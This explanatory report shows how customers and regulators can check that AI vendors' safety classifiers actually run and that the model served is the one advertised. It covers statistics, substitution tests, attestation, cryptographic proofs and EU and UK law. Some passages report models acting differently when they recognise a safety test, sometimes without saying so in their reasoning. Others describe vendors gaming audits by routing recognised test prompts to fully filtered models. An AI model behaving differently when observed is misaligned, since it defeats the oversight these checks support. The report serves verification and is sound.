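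Developers whose vendor lets them choose a safety level should set it in every request instead of relying on the default. In OpenAI's API, the field for cybersecurity work is "access_programs.cyber", and its values are "standard", "daybreak_blue" and "daybreak_red". Safeguards can also differ between APIs. An approved customer can get fewer refusals from GPT-6.1 Terra through OpenAI's Responses API, but the Chat Completions API always applies standard safeguards to that model. The test should use the live application's own project and code, because a company that tested one API and used the other would measure the wrong safeguards.

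### Reading the signals in each response

Anthropic's API returns several fields that help a tester work out what happened to a request:

| Field | What it records | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| stop_reason | "refusal" if a classifier refused and no fallback model answered | Shows a normal ending if a fallback model answered |
| stop_details.category | The policy area behind a refusal, such as "cyber" or "bio" | Can be empty even for a real refusal |
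| model | The model that produced the answer | Doesn't explain why a different model answered |
| usage.iterations | Each attempt, with its model and token counts | May omit the requested model later in a conversation |

In an example from Anthropic, Fable 5's classifier refuses a cyber request and Opus 4.8 answers it. The stop reason is "end_turn", as for any ordinary answer, and the refusal details are empty, so a tester who counted only stop reasons would wrongly record a miss. The refusal can be seen in a marker for the switch between models and in a usage record that lists both attempts, with no output from Fable 5.

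Even that marker can disappear, because after a fallback the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. A tester who kept the conversation going could end up testing Opus 4.8 without noticing. The simplest solution is to test the classifier with fallback off, then turn fallback on and test the final answers separately.

The API reports refusals as successful responses, so monitoring that tracks only errors will miss them. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and setting an alert for any gap between the two.

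A missing refusal flag is harder to interpret. If the model gives a harmful answer without a flag, the classifier could have misjudged the prompt or never run. If the model refuses without a flag, it probably did so because of its training. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, so they don't show whether the classifier was on.

The company can test the classifier with control prompts, which are requests it expects the classifier to block every time. A refusal flag on one shows that a classifier screened it. If a filter ran on a random 80% of traffic, 14 control prompts would have a 96% chance of exposing the gap. If it skipped only 1%, the company would need about 300 for a similar chance. But gaps are often not random, and a filter might cover the main chat window but miss overnight batch jobs, so the company should send control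 prompts through every route that reaches the model.

AWS customers can test whether a guardrail is in force by adding a harmless subject, such as tulips, to its blocked topics and then asking about tulips. If the model answers, the guardrail wasn't attached to that request. If the guardrail blocks the question, it is running, but the test doesn't show how well its content filters work.

### How many prompts are enough

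The company needs a fixed, private set of harmful and harmless prompts to measure how well the filter works. The harmless ones can come from real customer questions, especially those a filter might block by mistake. The harmful ones should cover each type of misuse in the written promise, in every language the customers use, and include some jailbreaks.

The company should get the vendor's permission before sending several hundred harmful prompts, because they look like an attack and could get its account suspended.

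Suppose the filter catches every harmful prompt in the set. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no misses in 300 trials, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. GPT-5 refused in all 20 of NBC's trials, which ruled out only miss rates above about 14%.

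A single miss in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. To show a rate below 1% despite one miss, the company would need 473 trials. It should set the number of trials beforehand, because adding prompts until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

Comparing two filters takes more prompts than checking one. Suppose the company wants to know whether an update reduced the share of harmful prompts blocked from 95% to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting changes in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of prompts in each group is:

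n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.925 × 0.075) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10)]² / 0.05² ≈ 435

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm level and the 0.842 from the power. The 0.925 is the average of the two block rates. The two groups need 870 requests in total, which would cost at most about $17 on Fable 5 at 400 input tokens and 300 output tokens per request. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more prompts, such as about 2,300 per group to tell 99% from 98%.

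The company can save effort by sending the same prompts before and after the update and looking only at those whose result changed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used this method, known as McNemar's test, to compare refusals of identical prompts under different conditions. If 6% of all the prompts went from blocked to allowed after the update and 1% went from allowed to blocked, about 220 prompts would be enough to detect the change, each sent once before and once after.

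All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. A company could reach 300 prompts by writing 30 versions of each of ten requests, but a filter that catches one version will probably catch most of the others. If results within each family have a correlation of 0.5, the set is worth only about 19 independent prompts:

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 19

If there were no misses, the company could then rule out only miss rates above about 15%. Garg and colleagues found similar clustering when native speakers checked an AI grader's labels. In Telugu, four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. Agreement was also much lower in Telugu than in the other Indian languages, which is a good reason to have a person check some of the grades in each language.

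Real attackers will try things the company hasn't thought of, so even if the prompts are independent, a 1% limit applies only to attacks like those in the company's set.

### Testing every week without constant false alarms

One clean test says little about next month, so the company will want to repeat it. But if each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%:

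1 − 0.95^52 = 0.93

The company could use a much stricter threshold each week, about 0.1%, but it would then miss more real changes. Checking a running total every day and stopping when it looks bad also makes false alarms more likely, because each check is another chance for one.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses an imaginary gambler to limit false alarms from repeated checks. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each batch of answers, bets that the current model's scores will differ from the original's. If nothing has changed, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. If the company raises an alarm only when the gambler reaches $20, it can check as often as it likes and keep the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

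Richter and colleagues tried this on three small open models after removing their safety training, and scored the answers for toxicity. The test detected the change in almost 80% of runs, each using up to 2,000 answers, for the altered versions of Llama 3 that were closest to the original. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. A buyer can also set a tolerance so that trivial differences don't set off the alarm.

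The overall score might still hardly change if a filter stopped blocking requests in only one narrow area, such as poisons. The company should therefore track its most important categories separately, which takes more prompts and divides the 5% among several tests.

### Detecting a changed or substituted model

A vendor or reseller may also change the model behind the filter. Many companies buy access through resellers, which could pass requests to a cheaper model without telling the buyer. A provider might quantize the model, or compress it to save computing power. Either change could affect what the model refuses.

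*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a widely used starting point for checking whether a service runs the same model as a trusted copy. The tester asks both to continue the same 25 passages, ten times each. If the models are the same, answers from the two sources should resemble each other as closely as answers from one source do. The tester measures resemblance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token, then shuffles the answers between the sources many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce.

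In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published models. Some differed as much as a different model would. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could alter the output. Many of these changes were probably ordinary cost savings, but customers had no simple way of knowing about them.

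This test has trouble when a provider swaps only some of the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the test did no better than chance when a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers and the genuine model supplied the rest. Asking a model to identify itself isn't a good alternative, because a hidden instruction can tell it to give another model's name. Models also correctly answered fewer than 5% of questions about their own size or compression.

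Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next token. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), these can reveal a change as small as one extra training step. But as of March 2025, Anthropic and several other providers did not offer them.

Newer tests therefore work from the text alone. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose at random from short lists of letters, numbers or colors. Models are bad at this, and the options they pick too often differ from model to model. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask about numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model often repeats the same answer to such a question, even if it is wrong, and other models are less likely to give that answer.

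*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for partial substitution, where a provider answers some requests with a different model from the one advertised. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to calculate how improbable each answer is. If most answers are normal but a few are very improbable, this suggests that another model wrote those few. The test requires a model with public weights, so it can't check Claude or GPT-6.

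*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for continuous monitoring that searches for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words. At the lowest randomness setting, even a tiny change to the model can switch which word it outputs.

| Test | Requests | Detection | API cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
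| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Median of 77% for compressed or watermarked models | Under $1 |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | $0.003 to $0.048, after building a reference for up to $0.96 |
| Fang and colleagues | About 100 to 700 questions, up to ten per request | All 155 full substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 checks | Up to $0.67, after building a reference |
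| API-TAIL | 200 | At least 69% for a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings | Under $0.16, plus computing time |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 per check | Ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 90% of the time | About $2.20 a year for hourly checks |

These figures come from different models and kinds of change, so they can't be used to rank the tests. API-TAIL, for example, is designed for a harder task than spotting a complete swap, and in one setting it detected none of the 10% substitutions.

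Chauvin and colleagues used such tests to monitor 53 commercial services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. The researchers also cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

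Fang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 from seven resellers that each offered it at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version at five of them and the more expensive version at only one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged two cheaper versions and one more expensive one. This is direct evidence that customers who pay less for a model with the same name may get something different. But the resellers, not Anthropic, set these tiers, and the test can't distinguish a swapped model from changed settings. It also didn't measure refusals.

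An honest provider can also trigger an alarm. In Miao and colleagues' tests, substantial changes to GPT-6 Sol's settings always triggered one, even though the model was the same. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that instructions added by a provider can cause false alarms in text-based tests, and instead checks which software tools a model chooses to use. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because of differences in numerical precision and low-level software. An alarm is a good reason to question the vendor, but not enough to accuse it of fraud.

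These tests can also check a vendor's account of its fallback model. If a vendor says its service uses a second model when busy, Miao and colleagues' method can estimate what share of the tested traffic that model answers. In simulations where each model answered half the requests, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points after 250 requests and 3 points after 1,000. *SLICE* (2026) keeps a running estimate of a similar share and updates its error limits as new answers arrive.

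Substitution tests can't show whether safeguards are on. A request to pick a random color doesn't trigger a cyber classifier, so a vendor could switch off every classifier and still pass. The buyer needs harmful prompts to test the filter and a substitution test to check the model.

### What a clean result can miss

A vendor can pass a test dishonestly by recognizing the test prompts and sending them to the full model with every filter on. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve this problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that a passed test covers only the samples in it and doesn't certify the service. A buyer can make detecting the test harder by sending the prompts from live accounts, mixed with ordinary traffic, and by holding some in reserve, since the vendor may recognize prompts it has already received.

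Testing can also change the result, even if the vendor is honest. An account that has just sent 200 harmful prompts may well fall under OpenAI's stricter rules for higher-risk accounts, so the last hundred results could look better than an ordinary user's. The buyer can compare early results with late ones or, if the vendor agrees, spread the prompts over several accounts.

Models may also recognize a test. When Garg and colleagues told four open models that a conversation was a scored safety evaluation, refusals of harmful prompts rose by an average of 13.8 percentage points, and refusals of harmless prompts rose by 3.9. A model that misses 25% of harmful prompts in normal use could miss only about 11% in an announced test. These models were fairly small and had their reasoning turned off, and Garg and colleagues cite a study that found only limited effects on behavior.

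Even if a buyer doesn't announce a test, the model may recognize it, and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a model can do so without mentioning it in its written reasoning. A buyer can't correct for this by subtracting 13.8 points, because the effect depends on the kind of test the model suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), suspicion of an abilities test was associated with more compliance, and suspicion of a safety test with less. The best approach is to write prompts that look like real customer messages. This problem mainly affects the model's own refusals, because a separate classifier is probably much less able to detect a test.

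Ruling out rare failures takes an impractically large test. By the rule of three, showing that a filter misses fewer than 0.1% of harmful prompts takes 3,000 such prompts without a miss, and showing that it misses fewer than 0.001% takes 300,000. The API charges might be affordable, but nobody is likely to write 300,000 truly different harmful prompts and check the answers. A buyer's test can therefore reveal a broken filter, but it can't show that a working filter is reliable enough to guard against catastrophic misuse, where one miss could matter enormously.

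Hidden weakening is even harder to detect because nothing flags it. Under Fable 5's original limits on AI research, for example, the only sign would have been a worse answer. A buyer could compare its answers with those from another account, but this would help only if the other account was exempt from the limits and the buyer already suspected which subject was affected. Hardware-based proof of which software handled a request could partly solve this problem.

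### Contract terms that make testing work

Some of these problems are easier to solve in the contract than in the test. A customer should ask for written notice before the vendor changes the model version, its numerical precision, a classifier or a default setting, including changes like OpenAI's new default Daybreak level. The vendor would still need freedom to tighten a filter immediately during an attack and explain afterward. With a list of dated changes, the customer could rerun its tests after a change instead of guessing when to run them.

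Access to logs would remove much of the ambiguity. For every request, including those that pass, the log should record which safeguards ran, their versions and their results. The buyer could then check whether a classifier had examined an ordinary answer. The Cyber Safety Review Board has proposed keeping cloud security logs for at least six months, which would be a sensible starting point. The log doesn't have to contain the prompts, so it could be compatible with zero data retention, although a customer with that option would have to keep its own copies of the prompts to investigate a failure.

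The customer should have the right to send harmful test prompts from live accounts without warning. The contract should specify who may send them, how many they may send, and how to keep the vendor's abuse team from suspending the account. One solution is to tell a small group at the vendor about the test but not flag the account in the systems that screen requests. The customer should also be free to share its results with its regulator and other customers. Small companies could then divide the work of writing and grading prompts.

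Remedies should depend on numbers that both sides agreed on in advance. If a test shows a miss rate above the limit, the customer could repeat it with new prompts. If each test has a 5% chance of failing a filter that meets the limit, two independent tests would both do so only once in 400 times. After a second failure, the vendor might have to fix the filter within 14 days, refund what the customer paid for it, and let the customer leave without a penalty if the repair fails. A refund alone gives the vendor little reason to worry if the filter costs $600 a month, so the right to cancel the whole contract would probably matter more.

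A small customer on standard online terms probably can't negotiate any of this, but it can still save its settings, send control prompts and keep its own record of the responses.

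## Audits, secure hardware and cryptographic proof

A buyer can't learn from its own tests what happened to other requests. The vendor has much better evidence about those and can share it by letting an auditor look inside the company. The vendor can also run its filter on hardware that signs a record of the software it loaded, or attach a mathematical proof to each answer.

### What auditors certify

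Business customers often ask a vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses how the vendor protects its systems and data. The vendor describes its system and controls, and the auditor compares them with published criteria. According to A-LIGN's *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting*, only the security criteria are required. The vendor can leave out "processing integrity", which Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, defines partly as whether processing is complete and accurate. That category comes closest to covering whether a filter screened every request.

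A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of time. Suppose a vendor lists "the cyber classifier is always on" as a control, and the auditor checks the logs for 25 random days of the year and finds it on each day. At 95% confidence, that rules out only a classifier that was off on more than about 11% of days. The vendor writes the system description and may leave the classifier out, so a buyer should check that the description names it.

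ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organization manages its AI systems. It requires policies, clear responsibilities, risk assessments and regular internal reviews, and a certificate means that an outside body found these in place. A buyer could learn from the certificate that somebody is responsible for testing the classifier, but not what its miss rate is.

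A vendor could hold both documents and still have a bug that skips the filter on overnight jobs. The vendor also usually chooses and pays its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can learn more if the vendor shares unpublished material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

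In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was probably low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

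The reviewers worked only from the report's internal version. It included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback did not change their conclusions. The veto power still matters because if a company blocked a harsher review, the public might never learn it existed.

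A second review in November had better terms. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact that data from the published review, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR again judged the catastrophic risk to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know that some evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

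Both reviews concern risks from the models as a whole, so neither could tell a customer whether a classifier had screened its requests.

### How a processor vouches for a filter

Attestation can answer that narrower question. It relies on processors that can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or change. A vendor could use one to prove that a named classifier screened a request:

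1. The vendor publishes the program that passes requests through the classifier, along with the program's hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code.
2. The processor loads the program into an enclave and calculates the hash of what it loaded. This is the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key that the chip maker or cloud company protects.
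4. The buyer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published hash. If they match, the buyer sends its request, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
5. The program runs the classifier and returns the answer with a new signed statement, which includes a hash of the request and the answer.

The last step links the proof to one exchange. Without it, the buyer would know that the right program was loaded, but not that it produced the answer. If the published program includes the filter's settings, loosening the filter's threshold also changes the measurement, so the buyer can detect it.

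*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The agent ran in an AWS enclave and answered messages on Telegram, where users could ask it for proof that a guardrail had checked its answer. The developer loaded their own instructions to the agent after the measurement, so those instructions stayed private.

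The researchers then tried to cheat by changing a line of the guardrail's code ten times, the signed statement 100 times and the answer 100 times, but the checks caught every attempt.

Running in the enclave made the system slower. With Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, the average time to screen a message and write an answer rose from about 2.5 seconds to 3.4. Creating the signed statement took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The enclave also needed a larger server, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much. The difference is about $133 a month, which a company with a small chatbot could probably afford.

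### What the signature doesn't prove

Llama Guard 3, the guardrail in this test, missed 46% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. A user could have received a valid proof that the filter had screened an answer despite these error rates. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

The classifier also ran outside the enclave. The protected program sent each message to a copy of Llama Guard through OpenRouter and acted on the reply. The signature therefore showed that the program had requested a check, but not which model OpenRouter's host had used. Running the classifier inside protected hardware would fix this, but a classifier of that size would need a more powerful machine.

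Each proof covers only one request. A buyer can protect its own traffic by rejecting every answer that arrives without a valid proof, but it can't tell whether the vendor also filters other customers' requests, which matters more to a scam victim or a regulator.

An attacker could forge the statements by exploiting a flaw in the processor or stealing the signing key. Users of this prototype also had to trust AWS to measure the program correctly. That seems reasonable when another company built the agent. But if AWS used the same method to prove that its own Bedrock guardrail had run, customers would be relying on AWS to verify its own product.

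Publishing the guardrail's code also lets a dishonest developer study it and find ways around the guardrail. A vendor like Anthropic would be reluctant to publish its classifiers for the same reason. But if it published only a hash, buyers could tell that the program had stayed the same without knowing what it did. The program could include a rule that quietly weakened some answers, as Fable 5's original limits did.

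*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) offers a way around this. The vendor loads its model into an enclave, and the auditor loads its test program and questions. The enclave runs the test, and the signed result goes into a public registry. Its prototype ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1.

The same method could work for a secret classifier. An auditor could measure its miss rate on private prompts and publish the result next to the classifier's hash. A customer who later received a signed statement with the same hash would know that the tested classifier had screened their request. The measured miss rate would still depend on how good the auditor's prompts were.

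### Proof that doesn't depend on the hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. For a language model, those numbers are its weights, the values it learned in training. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the weights. It can then attach a proof to an answer, and anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the answer can check that the model with those weights produced it.

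Checking a large calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Language models spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider says that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, once the provider can no longer change C, and test whether

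A(Br) = Cr

This takes only about 50 million multiplications. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system whose arithmetic wraps around at a prime number near 2.1 billion. With that arithmetic, a wrong C would pass the simple test at most once in about 2.1 billion tries. Real proof systems use more elaborate checks to cover every step of the model, and the checker doesn't need the weights.

Proofs need exact arithmetic, but models normally run on rounded decimals, and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds them. Researchers therefore usually convert the model to whole numbers and prove that version's computation. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. If the mismatches were independent, about 5% of 20-token answers would match the original's.

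The converted model may be nearly as good as the original. Solberg's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But a vendor that wants to prove its answers exactly has to serve the converted model.

### What a proof costs

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that the company built with outside researchers. These are its figures, as reported by Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), next to Solberg's for Sable:

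| | FlashProve | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Length of request tested | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| GPU time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

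The two teams used different GPUs and baselines, so the table can't show which system is more efficient. FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together. With a single request, it runs at about 17 tokens a second, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). By default, its proof confirms only one generated token, while Sable confirms the whole answer, including where it stops, for 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request.

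These proofs take a lot of computing time, but that time is falling quickly. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At its top speed, FlashProve would take about nine seconds. Attestable, a start-up that launched in August, reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on another model but has not published its code.

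A vendor could save money by proving only a sample. At FlashProve's overhead, proofs for 1% of requests would add roughly 70% to 95% to the GPU cost of serving the model. Suppose the vendor secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of a customer's requests, and the customer demanded proofs for 100 random ones after receiving the answers. The chance of catching at least one substitution would be 99.4%:

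1 − 0.95^100 = 0.994

Even sampled proofs would nearly double a vendor's computing bill, so the vendor would probably sell them as a premium option. Customers on the cheapest plans would then be least able to check what they had received.

Some methods require less computation but give up part of the guarantee. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which another provider can check with a fraction of the original computation. But the checker needs a copy of the model, so a customer couldn't use it to check Claude. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work to milliseconds by checking only a path through the network, while an older system took 388 seconds to prove a complete run of a small Llama model. However, the faster proof reveals the weights along that path.

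*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to avoid the conversion to whole numbers. The system checks that each step of the model's normal arithmetic stays within set rounding limits, and it supports the random word choice that chatbots normally use. Calibration on five models produced no false rejections in millions of checked pieces.

### Proving the filter instead of the model

A proof that Fable 5 generated an answer would confirm that the vendor had not swapped the model or altered its weights, including any refusal behavior trained into them. The proof would not cover a separate classifier unless the vendor also published a cryptographic commitment to the classifier's weights and proved, for each request, that those weights produced the classifier's output.

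That could be much cheaper than proving the main model's answer. If a classifier uses 1% as much computing power as the main model, and a proof takes 80 times as long as running the classifier, proving every verdict would add about 80% to the cost of serving the main model. Proving a random tenth of verdicts would add about 8%. FlashProve confirms only one token, but this would matter less for a classifier, which can give its verdict in a single token. This is an estimate, because the published tests of FlashProve and Sable cover general language models, not safety classifiers. FlashProve also handles only models that activate part of their network for each token, and a vendor's classifier may not be one.

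No large AI vendor appears to offer customers either kind of proof for its safety filters. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic has not announced any plan to add FlashProve to its commercial services, and that the system's code repository describes it as an unmaintained research project. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says that no other lab currently plans to use it.

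A company can show its own users that a guardrail ran, even if its vendor offers no such proof. Jin and colleagues have published their code, and cloud companies already rent out protected processors. A bank could run an open-source guardrail in an enclave, send its chatbot's traffic through it and give its customers or regulator a signed record for each answer. The bank would still have to take the vendor's word that the classifiers behind the model were on.

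## What regulators can require and check

Depending on the law, a regulator can set minimum safeguards for every tier, demand documents and access, or punish a company for making false statements about them. Few regulators have all three powers. The European Union comes closest, Britain's regulator has strong powers over a limited set of services, and American authorities rely mostly on punishing false statements.

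### The EU's minimum for powerful models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Models like Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra almost certainly passed that mark. Their providers must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

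The duties apply to the model, whatever plan the customer is on. They therefore probably cover a version with its safeguards lifted, at least when its underlying model is on sale in the EU, as with Mythos 5, which shares a model with Fable 5. But the Act doesn't require every version to have the same filters. A provider can argue that vetting keeps the risk of a looser version acceptable.

The Act's code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show compliance, accepts that argument in principle and lists giving access only to vetted users as one way to reduce risk. Companies that follow the code must also give independent evaluators free access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, so they can't have outsiders examine only their strictest product. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter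 on safety and security.

The minimum is narrow, however. The code names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Filters for harassment or ordinary scams mostly fall outside these risks, so a vendor can sell them as extras without breaching these duties. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not cover a deal like the Pentagon's.

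### Who answers for a filter the customer switched off

Under 2025 European Commission guidelines, a customer who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Switching off a filter uses no training compute, so the vendor stays responsible for the model and must include customers' ability to switch off the filter in its risk assessment.

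A customer that builds a product on a vendor's model has duties of its own. Suppose a dating app uses a general-purpose model to edit profile pictures and turns off the filter for sexual content. The app company offers the finished system under its own name, so it is responsible for what that system does. If users create fake nudes of other people, the company can't blame the vendor's default setting. It is less clear whether the vendor has also broken the law by letting customers turn the filter off. That may depend on whether it sold a bare model or a complete image editor.

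### The ban on "nudification"

That dating app would also be banned under the AI Act, which since December 2, 2026 has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), published when negotiators agreed on the text in May, explains that a company may not sell a system for making such content, or sell any system without reasonable measures to prevent it from doing so. The ban also applies to people who use a system to make such content.

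The reasonable-measures requirement matters most for paid tiers because it applies to general image tools not designed for abuse. It has no exception for paying customers. A company could still charge for its image editor, but it couldn't meet the requirement by putting the dangerous function behind a subscription, as xAI did with Grok in January.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For a company with €2 billion in turnover, 7% is €140 million, about a year's revenue from 1.5 million subscribers paying €8 a month. National authorities and the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees AI models, share enforcement. Victims can complain to them or go directly to court.

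Nobody yet knows exactly what counts as "reasonable". The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until January 8, 2027. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban to make large companies think harder about protective measures, but services hosted outside the EU will be more difficult to control. On the first day, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. It did so under a separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines but, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out, not the standalone apps themselves.

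### Making a company hand over the facts

A minimum standard does little if the regulator can't find out which providers fall below it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents a model's provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If those aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

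These powers look broad enough for the Commission to ask how much traffic runs with each filter off, which no cloud company's public terms disclose. But the Commission would have to think to ask, because a provider's technical documents describe how it built and tested the model, and could be complete and accurate without mentioning that, for example, a third of requests skip a classifier.

Britain's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, a similar power. Meta, WhatsApp, X and TikTok challenged it in court and lost on October 30, 2026. According to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026), the judges held that Ofcom decides what information it needs and that courts will review only whether its decision was rational. A company that objects to the burden must prove how much the request adds to the cost of its existing duties. Ofcom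 can also send a request to anyone it believes holds the information, which could include the company that supplies a platform's AI model.

### What has happened over Grok

Ofcom contacted X on January 5, 2026, while the Grok account was still undressing people in images on request, and opened a formal investigation on January 12. It is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before changing its service and whether it took illegal images down quickly (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw or to have the site blocked in the UK.

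Ofcom has done none of this to X over Grok. In an October update, it reported that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X did, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one.

While using its formal powers to collect evidence for the investigation, Ofcom found a gap in one of X's safeguards. X was supposed to keep pornography from accounts that hadn't proved their users were adults, but in certain circumstances those accounts could still see it. This is a good argument for checking access controls even when a company says it has them. X has since fixed the gap, and Ofcom has narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles complaints about it.

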